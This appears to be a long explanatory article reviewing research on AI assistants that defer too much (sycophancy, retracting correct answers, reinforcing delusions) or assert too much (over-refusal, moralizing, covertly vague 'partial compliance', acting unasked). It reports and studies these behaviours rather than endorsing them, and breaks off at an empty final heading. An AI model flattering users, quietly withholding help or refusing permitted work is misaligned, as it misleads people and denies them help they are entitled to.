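# The costs of over-deference and over-assertion in AI assistants

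## When an assistant defers or asserts too much

People ask chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to draft letters, fix code and explain test results, and also to help with decisions about money, work and family. An assistant helping with such decisions can fail its user in two opposite ways. Over-deference means going along with a poor plan when the user would have welcomed an objection, and over-assertion means objecting, lecturing, refusing or changing the task when the user would not have wanted it to.

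### Where an assistant gets its manner

An assistant is built on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Without further training, the model will continue any text. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, describes how OpenAI turns such a model into an assistant by training it on text formatted as conversations, in which the model generates only one participant's messages.

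Three parties have a say in how an assistant behaves. The developer is the company that trains the model, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The operator is a business or person that builds a product on the model, and the user is whoever is typing. (OpenAI uses "developer" for the customer that Anthropic calls an operator.) Operators mostly work through a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the model receives before the conversation and that the user usually cannot see. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's equivalent of the Model Spec, gives the example of an airline whose system prompt forbids any talk of current weather, presumably so that customers do not take the assistant's word on delays. A user of that app might well find the assistant evasive. Developers also use system prompts. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a system prompt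 update in January 2026 that made the default personality of one ChatGPT model more conversational.

Training on preferences goes deeper. The model writes two or more answers to the same request, and a person, or another model, picks the better one. From a great many such choices the developer fits a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score r. In the usual formulation the chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

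P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, while a gap of 2 gives the higher-scoring answer about an 88% chance. The developer then adjusts the assistant to produce higher-scoring answers. Training methods vary, and some don't use a reward model. According to Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, Anthropic also uses its constitution at this stage to rank responses and generate training text.

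The formula's score reflects what the judges liked when they read the answer, not how the user's plan turned out. If they liked agreement, the assistant learns to agree. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) reports that researchers disagree about what sycophancy is but share a worry that training may put the user's approval ahead of accuracy. Training can presumably push the other way too, since judges who reward caution will get a cautious assistant. Developers do not fully control the result. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that training can inadvertently teach behavior that conflicts with the Model Spec.

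### From silent compliance to acting unasked

Suppose a user's friend is opening a restaurant and has offered the user a share in it for $20,000. The user plans to pay from emergency savings and asks the assistant to write a letter accepting the offer. The plan is questionable but not absurd. People keep emergency savings for a lost job or a hospital bill, and a share in a new restaurant is hard to sell. The assistant could respond in roughly seven ways, listed here from least to most assertive.

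| Response | What it looks like in the restaurant case |
|---|---|
| Comply silently | The assistant writes the acceptance letter and adds nothing. |
| Comply and state a concern | It writes the letter and adds a sentence: this is your emergency money, and you may not be able to get it out quickly. |
| Ask a question | It asks whether the user has other money to live on if their income stops. |
| Propose an alternative | It writes the letter, and offers a second version that puts in $5,000 or makes acceptance depend on seeing the accounts. |
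| Redirect | It writes a letter asking the friend for more time, or explains how to build up savings, in place of the acceptance. |
| Refuse | It declines to write the letter. |
| Act unasked | With access to the user's email, it writes to the friend to put the deal off. |

The biggest step in the table is from proposing an alternative to redirecting, because the user no longer gets the letter. Questions are harder to place, because a question barely interrupts the user if it comes with a draft, but works like a small refusal if the assistant withholds the draft until the user answers. OpenAI asks its models to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking and, where they can, to ask the question and start on the work at the same time.

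The closest case in OpenAI's own document ranks surprisingly high on this scale. A user who is fed up with missing promotions asks for a resignation letter and plans to quit the next day. In earlier conversations, the same user had named a stable income and saving for a home as top priorities. In OpenAI's approved answer, the assistant pauses before drafting anything, mentions the down payment and lists other paths the user might consider. OpenAI marks simply supplying the letter as a violation. By the table above, the approved answer is redirecting, or very close to it, and only the user's earlier statements could justify it.

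An assistant can act unasked only if it can send messages, move money or change files. OpenAI, for example, allows an assistant helping someone through a difficulty with a colleague to offer advice, but never to message the colleague on its own initiative.

### What makes a response an error

Whether any of the seven is a mistake depends on the circumstances. Suppose two people send the same request about the restaurant. One has not thought about how long the money would be out of reach and would be dismayed to find out later. The other has a second reserve, has read the accounts and has been planning this with the friend for a year. Writing the letter without comment fails the first person but gives the second exactly what they wanted. A lecture on restaurant failures would irritate the second and might not help the first, who needed one fact and then the letter.

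The test is what the user would endorse, given their own goals and the relevant facts. Over-deference is going along with a request, belief or plan when that user would have wanted an objection. Over-assertion is objecting, redirecting, refusing, moralizing or acting unasked when that user would not have wanted it. Askell and colleagues use a similar standard for dependence on an assistant, which they accept if it is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. The relevant facts are those that somebody could have known at the time, so whether the restaurant later thrives or closes does not determine whether the assistant was right to stay silent or to refuse.

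A warm, agreeable tone is not a reliable sign that an assistant is deferring. Researchers often measure "social sycophancy" by counting signs such as validation, positivity and indirectness, but *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) found these measures closely tied to receptiveness, the habit of engaging with another person's view. They can therefore penalize an assistant for engaging well with a user's view. Prompting models to be more receptive could make them more deferential, but anchoring them first to their own independent judgment made them much more receptive and left that judgment intact. Deference is especially hard to identify in advice, which often has no agreed right answer to check against. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) argues that the same form of reply may be good communication in one advice setting and leave a bad assumption unchallenged in another.

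*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) lists social harmony, deference to perceived authority, uncertainty, strategic compliance and conflict avoidance as causes of agreement. It warns that using a single score for all of them may lead developers to train away behavior that users value.

Other definitions are based on truth. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) defines an assistant as sycophantic when excessive deference leads it to put agreement with the user ahead of objectivity or factual accuracy. This definition works for questions with a correct answer, but it doesn't cover the restaurant letter, in which every sentence could be true and the user could still have wanted a warning.

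Judging a response by the user's goals requires knowledge that assistants mostly lack. OpenAI notes that a model rarely knows the user's full situation or what the user will do with the answer. The test is therefore a standard for judging responses, and the assistant has to guess what would meet it. More information about the user should help, but it can also make the assistant more compliant. Hu and colleagues gave models stored notes from long-running conversations and asked them questions containing false statements tailored to the user. GPT-4o-mini, a small and now dated OpenAI model, scored 81 out of 100 on resistance to those statements without the notes and between 38 and 44 with them, depending on the memory system.

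Factual error is a separate failing from deference. An assistant that gets a tax rule wrong has made a mistake, but it has not deferred to anyone. Asking the same question again without the user's opinion can tell the two apart. If the assistant gives the same wrong answer, it was mistaken, but if its first answer had shifted towards the user's view, the assistant was deferring. OpenAI forbids this, saying that the factual content of a reply should not change with the phrasing of the question.

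The definition of over-assertion should also exclude refusals that protect other people. Read literally, it would cover a refusal to help the user cheat the friend, since the user would not have wanted that refusal either. But the user's goals don't determine what is owed to the friend. If half of the $20,000 belongs to a spouse who knows nothing about the offer, the assistant has a reason to speak up that has little to do with the user's interests. The exclusion covers only real dangers to others. Declining a request that the assistant could have met safely is over-refusal, which counts as over-assertion whatever reason the assistant gives.

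### Four hard cases

Suppose first that the user adds, "I know I could lose all of this, and I have made up my mind." A warning that restaurants often fail now gives them no new information. OpenAI has its models respect the decision once the user understands the concern, and Askell and colleagues describe the user's right to decide matters within their own life and purview. Repeating the warning anyway is over-assertion, and withholding the letter for the user's own good would be paternalism. But people accept only the risks they have in mind. This user may have thought hard about losing the money without considering a clause that makes investors liable for the restaurant's debts. The assistant can point to the clause once without reopening the decision, because the user never made a decision about it.

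The case changes more when the request rests on a false premise. Suppose the user believes they can withdraw the money at any time, but the offer they pasted into the conversation locks it in for five years. They are asking for a letter they would not send if they had read the terms properly. Complying silently is over-deference, even if the user thanks the assistant warmly. OpenAI reports that its August 2026 revision of the Model Spec clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, so it evidently thought this area needed work. If the assistant points out the five-year term and the user brushes this aside, the assistant need not argue. It can offer to state the user's understanding in the letter ("I take it that I can withdraw at any time"), and the friend will very likely correct it.

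If the user has asked for the letter only, with no advice, the assistant should leave out ordinary misgivings, and a paragraph on diversification is over-assertion. But the user gave that instruction without knowing what the assistant would find, and most people who ask for no commentary would still want one line telling them that the terms make them liable for the restaurant's debts. The definition therefore allows that line and very little else. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec is less clear. Its advice to flag a conflict with the user's long-term goals is a guideline, the weakest kind of rule, which context alone can override. Only explicit instructions can override its rule against withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. "No advice" plainly covers opinions, but it may or may not cover the liability clause. The instruction may also come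 from the operator of an app that outputs only letters, and the user may then not know that the operator has turned warnings off.

The last case is an assistant that objects politely and is wrong. It writes the letter but adds that the plan would leave the user with nothing to fall back on, although three messages earlier the user mentioned a second account holding a year's expenses. The objection is over-assertion because the user would not have wanted it, and it is also a factual error. Politeness makes the objection easier to bear but may also make it more persuasive, and a user who half trusts the assistant could turn down a sound offer because of it. Had the user never mentioned the second account, the concern would have been a reasonable guess, still unwanted but easy to dismiss in a sentence. The assistant's next reply matters more. It should drop the point if the user then mentions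 the second account, but if the user only sounds annoyed, the concern is as sound as before and taking it back would be over-deference.

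## What happens when assistants go along with poor judgement

Over-deference covers several failings. In the restaurant case, an assistant might correctly warn that the offer locks the money in for five years, then retract the warning because the user sounds annoyed. It might write the letter on the false premise that the money stays available. If the user mentions a quarrel with their spouse about the savings, it might assure them that they behaved perfectly well. If the user has drafted a thin business plan for the friend, it might call the plan excellent. Researchers have counted how often language models do each of these. Fewer have studied what happens to users afterwards, and most of those have focused on either approval of the user's conduct or mistakes that the assistant leaves uncorrected.

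### Quarrels and apologies

People often ask AI assistants who was in the wrong in an argument. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of approving replies in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum's users had found the poster at fault in all four, while OpenAI's GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of their behavior. All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they thought they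 were in the right and how willing they were to apologize or otherwise mend things. The table shows the difference in points between the approval and disapproval groups.

| Experiment | People | Felt in the right | Willing to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like wording | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
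| Real dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effect also appeared in participants' letters to the other person. Among those who had met with disapproval, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had met with approval. Neither the warmth of the wording nor the label significantly affected the two ratings, so telling people that advice comes from an AI probably won't protect them.

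Approval from an assistant may discourage people from apologizing by keeping their attention on their own side of a conflict. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that the approving replies were less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view. Someone who hears only their own side has little new reason to apologize, but the study did not test whether these omissions made people less willing to do so.

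The size of the effect is hard to interpret because every participant received either approval or disapproval. The one-point gap in the live chats could mean that approval made people surer of themselves, that disapproval made them less sure, or some of each. Cheng and colleagues considered neutral replies but found that people often took them for approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 1,099 people that did include a neutral chatbot. After one conversation about a conflict, the agreeable chatbot had not led people to blame the other person more, or to consider that person's perspective less, than the neutral one had. This suggests that part of the gap in the earlier experiments came from the disapproving replies, although blaming someone else is not quite the same as feeling in the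 right.

The approving replies in the live chats were also probably not all errors. In a preprint of the same work, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they chose ambiguous conflicts, where people might change their minds, and kept the stakes fairly low to spare participants distress. The chatbot heard only one side. Some of the people who became more convinced they were in the right may well have been, and in those cases the chatbot was not over-deferring.

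### Mistakes that go uncorrected

Over-deference is easier to identify in technical work, where one can test whether a repair works. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) gave 24 undergraduates two faulty machine-learning programs to fix, each with four planted errors, and 10 to 15 minutes for each program. Each student used an agreeable chatbot for one program and a corrective chatbot for the other. With the corrective chatbot, students closed on average 49% of the gap between the faulty program's score and the score of a fully repaired one. With the agreeable chatbot they closed 5%, which is statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. The sample was small and results varied widely between students, but the difference between the chatbots was statistically significant.

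The students brought mistaken ideas to both chatbots about equally often, and relied on both about equally. The agreeable chatbot endorsed the ideas and wrote code based on them. One student spent several turns fixing errors in code unrelated to the real fault, and said afterwards, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot". Unhelpful reliance of this kind made up 47% of interactions with the agreeable chatbot and 3% with the corrective one. Yet 17 of the 24 students did not notice that one chatbot was more agreeable, and some blamed their own questions for the poor advice.

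Correction did not always help either. One student rejected a valid warning about a bug in the program, ignored the suggested fix and then rated the corrective chatbot as unreliable. In quizzes before and after each task, the corrective chatbot made students more confident in correct statements, but the number of correct beliefs they held did not differ significantly between the two chatbots.

Two features of the design probably enlarged the gap. First, a separate model with access to the planted errors identified each student's misconceptions and passed them to both chatbots, so the corrective chatbot had more information than an ordinary assistant would. Second, Bo and colleagues had students write down their theories before they started. In pilot sessions, the two chatbots had behaved similarly when people just asked what was wrong with the code, because an open question contains very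 little for an assistant to agree with.

### Evidence chosen to fit the user's guess

An assistant can also mislead someone without endorsing anything false. Batista and Griffiths (2026) tested this in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, using a version of a puzzle that psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule. A natural guess is "even numbers going up by two", but in this version any three even numbers fit the rule. Over three rounds, 557 people stated a guess, rated their confidence in it out of 100, and received further sequences from a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

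The groups differed in how the chatbot chose the sequences. When it took them from a random list of even numbers, 29.5% of people found the rule. With ordinary GPT-5.1, which had no instructions about how to choose, 5.9% did, no better than the 8.4% among people whose chatbot was told to pick sequences that fitted their guess. Confidence rose by 5 points with ordinary GPT-5.1 and fell by 57 points in the random group, where people kept seeing their guesses fail.

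A perfectly unbiased reasoner could fall into the same trap. Under Bayes' rule, belief in a hypothesis h after seeing data d is proportional to the earlier belief multiplied by the probability of d if h is true:

p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) × p(h)

Suppose the numbers run from 2 to 100. Of the 125,000 possible sequences of three even numbers, only 48 rise by two. A random draw would produce 8-10-12 one time in 48 if the rule were "rising by two", and one time in 125,000 under the true rule, "any three even numbers". Someone who takes 8-10-12 for a random draw should therefore raise the odds on "rising by two" about 2,600-fold. But if the chatbot picked 8-10-12 because the user had just mentioned rising by two, the sequence is no evidence about which rule is right. A random draw such as 14-62-30 would have ruled out the user's guess.

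Batista and Griffiths prove a general version of this. Let d₀ be what everyone saw at the start and d₁ the data that the chatbot generates to match a user's guess. If users guess each rule as often as d₀ makes it probable, then on average

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

The exchange does not change users' average belief in the true rule, but each user becomes more confident in the guess they started with.

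The experiment supports this account less firmly than the fivefold gap suggests. The comparison between the random group and ordinary GPT-5.1 was exploratory. In a comparison that Batista and Griffiths had planned in advance, people shown sequences chosen to fit their guess did not do significantly worse than people shown sequences chosen to contradict it (8.4% against 14.1%). Dropout was also uneven, with 16% of the random group giving no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of the people whose sequences fitted their guess. The task took about five minutes, and participants had little at stake.

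A tendency to please may not be why ordinary GPT-5.1 did badly. Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that a model may instead treat a stated guess as a request for matching examples. A version told to flatter participants, but given no instructions about choosing sequences, did no worse than ordinary GPT-5.1. With that version, 11.8% of participants found the rule, so praise does not seem to have been what kept people from finding it.

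### Political opinions

The same distinction between praise and evidence appears in conversations about politics. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes their design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, an article on the psychology news site PsyPost. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with an ordinary GPT-4o chatbot, one instructed to validate their views, or one instructed to question them, while a control group chatted about cats and dogs. The second covered abortion, immigration and healthcare, with 1,019 people and a newer model, GPT-5.

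Brief conversations with the validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the questioning chatbots had the opposite effect. People who had talked to a validating chatbot also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. They considered the chatbot unbiased, while people who had talked to a questioning chatbot thought it highly biased. A more extreme opinion is not necessarily worse, and the more likely harm is that people form it from one-sided facts given by a source they believe is neutral.

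In the third experiment, with 1,183 people, Rathje and colleagues tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Some chatbots offered facts on one side of the issue, while others only validated or disagreed. The one-sided facts were the main cause of the shift in attitudes, and validation mostly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation. An assistant that stopped complimenting users could therefore still do harm if it kept choosing facts to suit them. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a formal model, in which restricting a sycophantic chatbot to true statements made runaway false belief less common but did not eliminate it.

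Ordinary assistants may affect political views much less than assistants instructed to agree or disagree with users. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, point out that Rathje and colleagues found an effect on attitudes only for models with such instructions, and none for standard models. But in the UK trials reported in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), people who used models with sycophantic instructions formed much the same beliefs as people who used unaltered models. Participants were looking up information on political issues, and perhaps people looking for facts express fewer opinions for a model to echo.

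### Retracted answers and inflated praise

The evidence is thinner for the other two failings in the restaurant case. Researchers have mostly studied them with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions for scoring models, with no user present. Batista and Griffiths cite a benchmark of medical and mathematical questions by Fanous and colleagues, in which models went from a right answer to a wrong one in about 15% of cases after the user disagreed. None of these experiments isolated the effect on a person of hearing a correct answer and then a retraction. A patient could be harmed this way, but a user who sees the assistant change its answer may also trust it less and check elsewhere.

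The evidence on inflated feedback is similar. Benchmarks show that models judge a piece of writing more favorably when the user claims to have written it. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), the only direct test on users, detected no difference in the quality of emails that people revised with more and less sycophantic assistants. But these were complaint emails, which are short and familiar, and false praise for a business plan or a first novel could do its author much more harm.

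### From one session to lasting harm

Most of these experiments lasted minutes and relied on what people said about themselves. An intention to apologize, rated right after a chat, can fade or grow by the next morning, and a friend may change the person's mind. Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week test in which 1,364 Americans either went without a chatbot or talked about personal matters every other day with one that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them.

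People who had the agreeable chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than those who had the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. They were also more inclined to turn to the chatbot for personal advice, and felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives. That comparison may explain their lower satisfaction, but the statistical evidence is indirect. The differences are small, and Ibrahim and colleagues had registered social satisfaction as an exploratory measure.

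Several of the expected harms did not appear. People with the agreeable chatbot were no more certain of their views than people with the neutral one, and their certainty did not increase over the three weeks. They did not become less intellectually humble. They also did not come to rate themselves further above the average person, which contrasts with the result of Rathje and colleagues. However, the chatbots kept no memory between sessions, so the trial cannot rule out effects that depend on an assistant remembering a user's beliefs between conversations.

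Conlon and Schwardmann report the result that is hardest to reconcile with the expectation that agreeable assistants distort judgment. They gave 1,510 Americans decisions from a set of 30, such as how to divide money between savings and a fund, how much to share with a stranger, or what someone owes in tax. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided alone, while others decided after chatting for about three minutes with a chatbot about as agreeable as typical commercial models. The chatbot was sycophantic, in that 62% of the considerations it raised favored the user's initial leaning.

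Even so, the chats pulled people away from their first leanings. The gap between the average choices of people leaning in opposite directions shrank by about a fifth. On questions with a correct answer, people's errors also became slightly smaller. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann had asked for predictions, 82% expected the gap to widen. The best explanation is probably that a mildly agreeable assistant still mentions things the user hadn't thought of, and people with a firm leaning have the most to learn from the considerations against it.

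But when Conlon and Schwardmann instructed the chatbot to make users feel confident in their leaning, the share of supporting considerations rose to 77% and the gap no longer shrank measurably. These users ended up about as attached to their first leaning as people who had no chatbot. As in the political conversations, the choice of arguments mattered more than flattery.

These findings are compatible with the failures of Bo's students, because Conlon and Schwardmann compared an agreeable assistant with no assistant, while Bo and colleagues compared one with a franker assistant. An agreeable assistant can leave a user better off than no assistant would, but worse off than a franker one would. The decisions in the larger experiment also involved at most a few dollars, and most participants had no reason to be attached to their first idea. Someone about to put their emergency savings into a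 friend's restaurant may respond very differently to the same conversation.

### Reinforced delusions

The most serious reports concern people who developed wildly false beliefs after long conversations with a chatbot. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling* reports that the Human Line Project has documented almost 300 cases. Batista and Griffiths cite a June 2025 New York Times article about people who spiraled after asking a chatbot questions, and Cheng and colleagues cite CNN's August 2025 coverage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. A lawsuit contains one side's allegations, and news outlets tend to cover the most striking cases.

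Chat logs are better evidence of what the assistant wrote. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyzes about 391,000 messages from 19 people. Nine had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as schemes for travelling faster than light, and nine had discussed whether the AI was sentient. Four believed they had supernatural powers, and three felt that someone was watching them. The logs from GPT-5 still contained sycophancy and delusions, so the problem did not end with GPT-4o, whose April 2025 update OpenAI withdrew because it was too agreeable.

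These cases also involve far more messages than the experiments. The logs average more than 20,000 per person, compared with about nine per decision in Conlon and Schwardmann's chats. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the mean was about 82, so a minority of very long conversations must account for most of the text. If the loop that Batista and Griffiths describe strengthens with every exchange, the people in the logs went through it far more often than any laboratory volunteer. Reinforcement is therefore a credible explanation, but the logs cannot establish it. Someone who is already becoming delusional may talk to a chatbot for hours because of the delusion, and nobody can observe how the same person would have fared with a franker assistant or with none.

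The cases are even weaker evidence of frequency. Conlon and Schwardmann report that ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in February 2026, so 300 cases among them would be one in three million. That figure is worthless as a rate because nobody knows what share of cases reaches a project that collects them, how many of the people would have become ill anyway, or how many used another chatbot. Estimating the rate would require a representative sample of users, a comparison group, and clinical assessment of both.

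## What happens when assistants redirect, refuse or lecture

The user described earlier has a second reserve, has read the restaurant's accounts and has planned the investment for a year. If an assistant argues with them or withholds the letter, they may go without the help or spend time getting it. They may also resent being treated as someone who hasn't thought about money. And if the assistant persuades them, they may turn down a sound offer. That loss is easy to overlook because someone who abandons a good plan rarely finds out how it would have gone.

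### Help withheld

Researchers measure over-refusal by sending models requests that are safe to answer and counting how many they decline. Röttger and colleagues released an early test, XSTest, in 2023. A model might, for example, refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program because of the word "kill". Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, summarize two later tests. OR-Bench found that over-refusal varied substantially between families of models. HalluLens showed that models can also be too cautious about facts. One large Llama model made up the fewest answers among the questions it attempted, but it wrongly declined 57% of the questions that had an answer.

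The most recent refusal rates come from *RefusalBench* (2026), which compares models on identical biology research prompts. The prompts are sorted into benign, borderline and dual-use, meaning that the answer could help both legitimate research and an attack. Overall, models refused 30% of the time, but the rate ranged from 0.6% for three models, including DeepSeek V3.2, to 94.9% for Kimi K2.6. A model can have a low overall rate because it answers dangerous requests, so the benign prompts are the better measure of over-refusal. Three models refused more than half of the benign prompts, which were written as legitimate research requests. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused 58% of the benign prompts and 52% of the borderline ones, so its refusals did not increase with the risk.

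Developers are unusually wary of biology, so these rates are probably a poor guide to how often an assistant refuses to write a letter or explain a tax form. Assistants also refuse requests that raise no concern about weapons. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) describes work by Pattison and colleagues on "blind refusal", in which models decline to help people get around a rule even if the rule is unjust or absurd.

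An assistant can also withhold help without saying so. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues had 480 people rate 3,840 replies to ambiguous requests. Participants read a request and a harmless or malicious motive for it, then saw a reply that complied fully or withheld some or all of the help. The motive made almost no difference to their ratings. Flat refusals lowered ratings of helpfulness and satisfaction the most. Explaining the refusal or suggesting a related topic lowered them somewhat less, and "partial compliance" lowered them less than half as much as a flat refusal.

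Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance to keep users both safe and satisfied. They define it as a reply that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague, with no statement that anything is missing. Participants rated the replies immediately and never had to use them. A biologist who receives a vague protocol and takes it for the best available answer may be worse off than one who is refused and asks a colleague.

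### Time and attention

A refusal or a lecture also takes time to read and work around. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, looked for signs of this in public logs of real conversations. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev compared how often refused users and answered users sent another message after the first reply, which is close to an experiment.

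Kireyev made 13 reasonably precise comparisons, each covering one model in one collection of conversations. In seven, a refusal made users less likely to continue. The drop ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-4o to 17 for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The other six showed no clear effect. For GPT-3.5, users were an estimated 8 points more likely to continue after a refusal, though the margin of error was very wide. Kireyev attributes this to persistent users who kept retrying the refused request.

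Leaving and staying are both hard to interpret. Users may leave because a refusal made them give up or because a full answer gave them what they needed. The GPT-3.5 users who stayed after a refusal still lost time rewording their requests. The study also included only requests that a moderation tool had rated as at least slightly risky, so some of the refusals were presumably right. It shows that refusals drive some users away, but it doesn't measure how much time the others lose.

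An unneeded warning attached to a complete answer wastes much less time, perhaps a few seconds, though users who see many of them may stop reading the ones that matter. Explaining a refusal also adds reading time, and it helps less as refusals become more common. Nahar and colleagues showed 599 American adults 18 questions with answers from an AI system. Depending on the group, the system declined none, two or four of the questions, with or without half a sentence of explanation. When it declined two, an explanation raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a 5-point scale. When it declined four, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not statistically significant.

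### Being presumed foolish or fragile

Unrequested help can imply that the person could not have managed alone. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (Harari and Amir, 2025) tested this by asking full-time workers in the United States to imagine preparing a client presentation. In the first experiment, 761 people read either that they had asked ChatGPT or a colleague for help, or that the help had arrived unasked. They then rated statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence".

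People found unasked help from the AI more threatening than help they had requested (2.70 against 2.37), and they were less willing to accept it (4.91 against 5.43). Unasked help from a colleague was about as threatening as unasked help from the AI, at 2.83, but requested help from a colleague was much less threatening, at 1.83. People seem to dislike uninvited help from anyone, and asking for help reduces the threat less when the helper is an AI.

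A second experiment, with 571 people, tested whether asking permission first makes unrequested help less threatening. Some participants read that an AI add-on had drafted the presentation without being asked, and others that it had offered to and waited for a yes. Participants found the offer no less threatening than the finished draft (2.93 against 2.84, a difference that chance could easily explain), and both more threatening than requested help (2.47). This suggests that an assistant that asks "Would you like to hear a concern?" may offend as much as one that simply states the concern.

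These differences are modest, and they come from reactions to an imagined scene in which the AI offered to help with the work. Neither experiment tested objections to the plan. An objection could well hurt more because it implies a mistake, though it might hurt less if it contains a fact the user needs.

The closest evidence on moralizing comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Kireyev cites an analysis by Pasch of about 50,000 of these votes, in which refusals on ethical grounds won 8% of comparisons, compared with 36% for ordinary answers. The prompts that drew refusals may have differed from the others in ways the analysis did not adjust for. The votes also don't show whether people were annoyed by a moral judgment or disappointed at getting no answer.

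The experiment by Nahar and colleagues suggests that people strongly dislike not getting an answer, even when they aren't lectured. The refusals contained no moral judgment, only a statement that the system was unable to answer, yet people rated them far below every other response. They were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. Refusing some questions also didn't make the system's other answers seem more accurate. But satisfaction is a poor measure of the harm a refusal does, because anyone who acted on the false answers would have been better off with no answer.

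### A wrong steer that the user follows

A mistaken objection can do far more harm than frustration or a few lost minutes if the user believes it. The best evidence on whether people act on what assistants tell them is a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 people, broadly representative of the British population. Most spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies and interests.

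The researchers tested eight versions of the chatbots that discussed personal problems, varying whether the instructions stressed safety, whether they asked for concrete recommendations, and whether the model received personal details about the participant. All participants knew that the advice came from an AI and had been told to treat it with caution. Two to three weeks later, about 95% returned and reported whether they had followed the advice.

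| Group | Reported following the advice |
|---|---|
| Discussed hobbies or interests | 59.5% |
| Discussed a personal problem | 75.6% |
| Personal problem, no personal details given to the model | 73.6% |
| Personal problem, personal details given to the model | 77.7% |
| Personal problem of very high severity | 62% |
| Advice with high or very high stakes | Over 60% |

AI graders rated the stakes of advice by how consequential the action was, how easily the person could reverse it and how long it would take. People did not follow high-stakes advice significantly less often than trivial advice. They more often followed advice that surprised them, but Luettgau and colleagues did not vary surprise experimentally, so they cannot say that it was the cause.

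The advice produced no lasting gain in well-being. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed a hobby, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. The two groups also gave similar answers when asked whether the advice they followed had made them feel better. In every group, roughly 6% to 8% of people had developed symptoms of depression or anxiety above a clinical threshold, so the trial found no sign of widespread harm. However, a filter removed harmful replies before anyone saw them, and without it 22 participants would have received at least one.

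The 75% figure overstates how far the assistant changed people's lives. People reported their own behavior, and someone who already planned to see a doctor may count a suggestion to do so as advice they followed. The participants had come to discuss a problem, so most of the advice was welcome. The hobby group is closer to unsolicited advice, because its chatbot had no instructions to advise anyone. It still offered about 0.4 pieces of advice per exchange, and most people reported following some. But a gardening tip is easy to follow, and neither group shows whether people give up a plan because an assistant objects to it. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment suggests that some would, since a few minutes of chat moved people away from their first leaning.

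Mistaken objections do more harm when more users heed them. Suppose 100 people with sound plans each receive a polite, confident and wrong warning. If 5 of them heed it, the main harm is the time the other 95 waste reading it. If 60 heed it, most of the group loses a good plan. Correct warnings are also more valuable when more users heed them, so this isn't a reason to stay silent. But the assistant cannot treat its objections as harmless suggestions for the user to filter, particularly when the stakes are high and users show little sign of filtering more.

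Users may not judge advice by the quality of the argument either. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, found that people followed moral advice just as readily when it came without reasons. The same was true when the advice was attributed to a human moral advisor, so they suggest that advice of any kind offers an easy way out of a dilemma. The influence may also last. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports lasting effects from chatbots instructed to conceal which way they were steering users.

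### Directive guidance in real conversations

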